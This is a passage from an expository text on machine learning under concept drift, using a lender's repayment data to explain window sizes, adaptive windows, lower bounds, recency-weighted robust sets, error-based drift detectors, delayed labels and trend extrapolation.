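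Suppose a group's repayment rate has fallen by 0.1 percentage points with each new record and now stands at 60%. The lender estimates it by averaging the group's latest records:

| Records in the window | Typical sampling error | Error from staleness |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 points | 1 point |
| 63 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 250 | 3 points | 13 points |

The theory began with a pure form of concept drift, in which the correct labelling rule changes but the mix of cases does not. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied a learner that picks the rule disagreeing with the fewest recent cases. They assumed noise-free labels, which makes the problem easier because r cases then locate the right rule to within about 1/r instead of 1/√r. The error scales with the square root of Δ. For Δ = 0.001, the best window is about 32 cases and the error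 is about 0.06. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, also let the joint distribution of features and labels drift.

*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) introduced discrepancy, the measure of drift used here. Earlier work measured the change in the whole distribution, which can be large even when nothing relevant has changed. If customers switch to another brand of phone and no candidate rule uses the brand, the distribution changes but the discrepancy is zero. For a class of rules with VC dimension d, a standard measure of the class's flexibility, the paper's error bound is of order (dΔ)^(1/3).

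### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

Few lenders know Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, choose the window from the data:

1. Start with the latest case, so r = 1.
2. Measure every candidate rule's error on the last r cases and on the last 2r.
3. If sampling noise could explain the largest difference, double r and repeat.
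4. Otherwise stop, and train on the last r cases.

Doubling the window always reduces the sampling error, and the older data adds an error of at most the difference between the two windows. The algorithm therefore never has to estimate the drift itself.

For classification, a single training run is enough to compare every rule. The learner flips the labels in the newer half of the 2r cases and trains on all of them. If the relationship has not changed, the flipped and unflipped labels cancel out and no rule beats chance. If it has changed, some rule fits both the older half and the flipped newer half. The run has to find the best rule or come provably close, which is computationally hard for many classes of rules.

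The resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. The constant is large because the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21. Even with the other constants at one, the guarantee is uninformative for windows below about 440 cases. However, it depends on the largest difference between the present and any moment in the window, not on the sum of the small steps, so if repayment rates swing back and forth around payday, the window can cover many swings. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) adapts the idea to estimating frequencies, such as the share of customers in each group, without knowing in advance how many groups there are.

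### Lower bounds and sudden changes

No algorithm can avoid this trade-off. Barve and Long show in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* that coming within ε of the best rule requires a drift rate of at most order ε³/d, which matches the cube-root error. Mazzetto and Upfal prove a similar limit for any schedule of permitted drift. For every algorithm, some permitted sequence of distributions produces, with probability at least 1/8, an error of the same order as their bound.

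These limits allow for arbitrary label noise. The lender's noise is milder because the best rule is wrong for 10% of H customers and 40% of L customers, less than half in each group. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise of this kind permits the square-root rate again, with an excess error of order √(dΔ/(1 − 2η)), where η is the highest noise rate. The improvement disappears as a group's repayment rate drifts through 50%, which is when the lender's decision should change. It may also be unachievable in practice, because the paper proves, under a hardness conjecture, that fast algorithms for linear rules cannot in general do better than the cube root of Δ.

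An abrupt change breaks the assumption. Helmbold and Long give the extreme case, in which a coin toss decides the next label and no algorithm can expect to be right more than half the time. After a jump, the error bound for any window that includes earlier records contains the full size of the jump. Suppose the repayment rate of H customers falls overnight from 90% to 40%. With a window of 63 H records, the average drops below 50% only after about 51 new records arrive. With a window of 250, it takes about 200. Until then, the lender keeps lending to a group in which most people default.

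*Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* limits only the average drift over a sequence, and so allows occasional larger changes. It bounds the total error over the sequence, which guarantees little about the cases just after such a change.

### A worst case centred on recent data

A limit on the speed of change also provides what min-max training lacked earlier, a reason to choose one uncertainty set over another. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, build a Wasserstein set around past data in which newer records count for more. They assume that between one period and the next, no part of the distribution moves further than a distance ρ. The chance that the next period's distribution lies outside a set of radius ε is then at most about

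$$\exp\!\big(-c\,n_{\text{eff}}\,(\varepsilon-\bar a\,\rho)^2\big),$$

where ā is the weighted average age of the records, n_eff is the effective sample size and c is a constant. Old records raise n_eff but also raise ā. The formula holds for the simplest Wasserstein distance once ε is large enough to cover both the drift and the sampling error.

The weights that make this bound smallest fall in a straight line with age a:

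$$w_a\;\propto\;\max\{0,\;\varepsilon/\rho-a\}.$$

If the radius is ten times the drift per period, the latest record gets 20% of the weight and the one before it 17.8%. The weights continue to fall in a straight line to 2.2% for the ninth record, and older records get no weight. For the same radius, the best equally weighted window holds six records, and the best exponential smoothing gives the latest record 27%. The straight-line weights make the exponent about 12% larger than either alternative does. For versions of the Wasserstein distance that penalize long moves more heavily, the best weights stay nearly level over recent records and then drop sharply.

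If there is any drift, the radius cannot shrink to zero, however long the history. Keehan and colleagues say it grows at most with the cube root of ρ when drift is small. That is roughly right for a single uncertain quantity, but their formula has a second term that depends on the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, a drift a thousand times slower would shrink this term by only about 37%.

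The assumption suits quantities that change gradually, such as the amount of money a customer repays, but it suits yes-or-no labels poorly. If a repayment rate falls from 90% to 89.9%, a small part of the distribution has to move all the way from "repays" to "defaults", and ρ must cover that whole distance. A lender that counts mistakes would gain little from the radius anyway, because label flips raise every rule's worst-case error equally. Any improvement would have to come from the recency weights.

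In the experiments, a seller orders stock before knowing demand and loses 4 for each unit short and 1 for each unit left over. Demand came from 1,000 simulated consumers whose probability of buying wandered at random. Each of 1,000 simulations had 100 past observations, the last 30 of which were used to tune the methods. When demand hardly drifted, weighting all observations equally had the lowest cost, and exponential smoothing slightly beat the robust method because it has one setting to tune instead of two. As the drift grew, the robust method came to have the lowest cost and equal weighting the highest. A rival method, which intersects a separate set around each observation, did worse than the weighted set throughout. Because the demand was simulated and the problem had no features, these results don't show how well the method would predict labels.

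### Detecting a change from the model's errors

Windows and weights forget at a fixed pace even when nothing changes. A drift detector instead keeps all the data until the model starts making more mistakes. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a widely used one:

1. After each new label, compute the model's error rate p over the i cases since the last reset, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
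2. Remember the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest.
3. When p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start storing cases.
4. When p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare a drift and train a new model on the cases since the warning.
5. If the error falls back before that, treat the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose the lender's rule has been wrong in 25% of 400 cases when the market reverses and the error jumps to 75%. On average, the warning comes after about 19 more labels and the alarm after about 38, so the new model has only 20 cases to learn from. If the error rises only to 35%, the alarm takes about 380 labels. A long stable history also slows the detector, because p averages over all of it. After 4,000 stable cases, even the jump to 75% takes about 110 labels to detect.

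Lower thresholds would speed up detection but cause more false alarms, and each false alarm makes the lender discard good records. Testing after every label also makes false alarms more likely, because each test can trigger one by chance. Gama and colleagues report no alarms on census data from a single point in time, which is reassuring but comes from only one dataset.

On eight artificial datasets, the detector helped neural networks and decision trees, sometimes greatly, but did little for a simple linear classifier. In one case it cut a network's error from 35.1% to 0.2%. The task on real electricity prices from New South Wales was to predict whether prices in the final week would be above or below their recent average. A decision tree trained on all earlier data was wrong in 23.5% of cases, and one trained on only the last year of that data was wrong in 24.7%. Training on the period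 the detector chose reduced the error to 19.9%, compared with 19.0% for the best starting point found by a search with hindsight.

Covariate shift can also set off the alarm, so the lender still has to decompose the lost accuracy before choosing a remedy.

### Late and missing labels

Labels can arrive late, as when a loan officer learns of a default months after granting the loan. In *What Changed?* (2026), a detector noticed a change in the feature-label relationship after 1,300 cases when labels came at once, after 2,300 when they came 1,000 cases late, and after 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late. The delay did not affect its detection of changes in the mix of features, which needs no labels. *DT-GOL* (2026) uses the term "blind adaptation zone" for the period when the relationship has changed but labels reflecting the change have not yet arrived.

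If labels arrive k cases late, the window method's error bound also grows, to 1/√r + (r + k)Δ. For Δ = 0.001, the best window is still 63 cases, but a delay of 200 cases adds 0.2 to the bound, more than doubling it.

Delay is worse when it depends on the label. Customers who repay early produce their labels early, while a default becomes certain only after the deadline, so the newest complete records contain too many good payers. Refused customers never produce labels. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two cases: if neither the label nor the model's decision affects which labels arrive and when, the measured error is merely out of date; otherwise, it is biased. Lending to a random sample, as before, corrects the bias from refusals. The lender can correct the bias from early repayment by counting only loans whose deadline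 has passed, but this lengthens the delay.

### Following a drift and extrapolating its trend

The methods so far all lag somewhat behind the drift. A lender that sees a rate falling steadily might instead predict its next value. In the earlier example, where the rate fell by 0.1 points per record, fitting a straight line to 250 records and extending it to the next one gives a typical error of about 6 points, compared with about 7 for the average of the last 63 records. The gain is small even though the trend is perfectly regular, because estimating a slope adds noise. A line fitted to only 63 records has an error of about 12 points.

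Extrapolation can work very well if the change follows a simple path. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a method on two crescent-shaped groups of points that rotated by 18 degrees at each step. After training on 15 steps, the method assigned over 97% of points to the correct group in the next five. According to the paper, real benchmarks typically have no such known path.

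In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested extrapolating a network's parameters on tasks that included modelling and summarising news, sorting academic papers, and classifying satellite images and school yearbook photographs. On later news, a summarisation model trained once in January 2012 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) about 30% higher than one updated every month, so updating was clearly needed. To extrapolate, they took the latest change in the parameters and added it again, multiplied by a step size.

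This did worse than using the latest model. For news summarisation, even the best step size, chosen using future data, was often below one and sometimes negative, which means moving back towards the older model. Averaging past models usually hurt as well. Shrinking all the parameters slightly helped on the news text but not on the other tasks. The comparison also included worst-case training over groups and invariant risk minimisation, and no method consistently beat the latest model.

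A lender can check whether extrapolation would have helped in its own market, provided the test data come later than the training data. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) warn in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* that random splits can bias error estimates under concept drift, and they recommend test data that resemble the cases to come. A random split lets the model train on records from the same weeks as the test cases, which hides most of the error caused by outdated training data. A better approach is to train on the labels the lender had by some past month and test on the loans it made next. The lender can repeat this for several months to choose its window, weights or trend.
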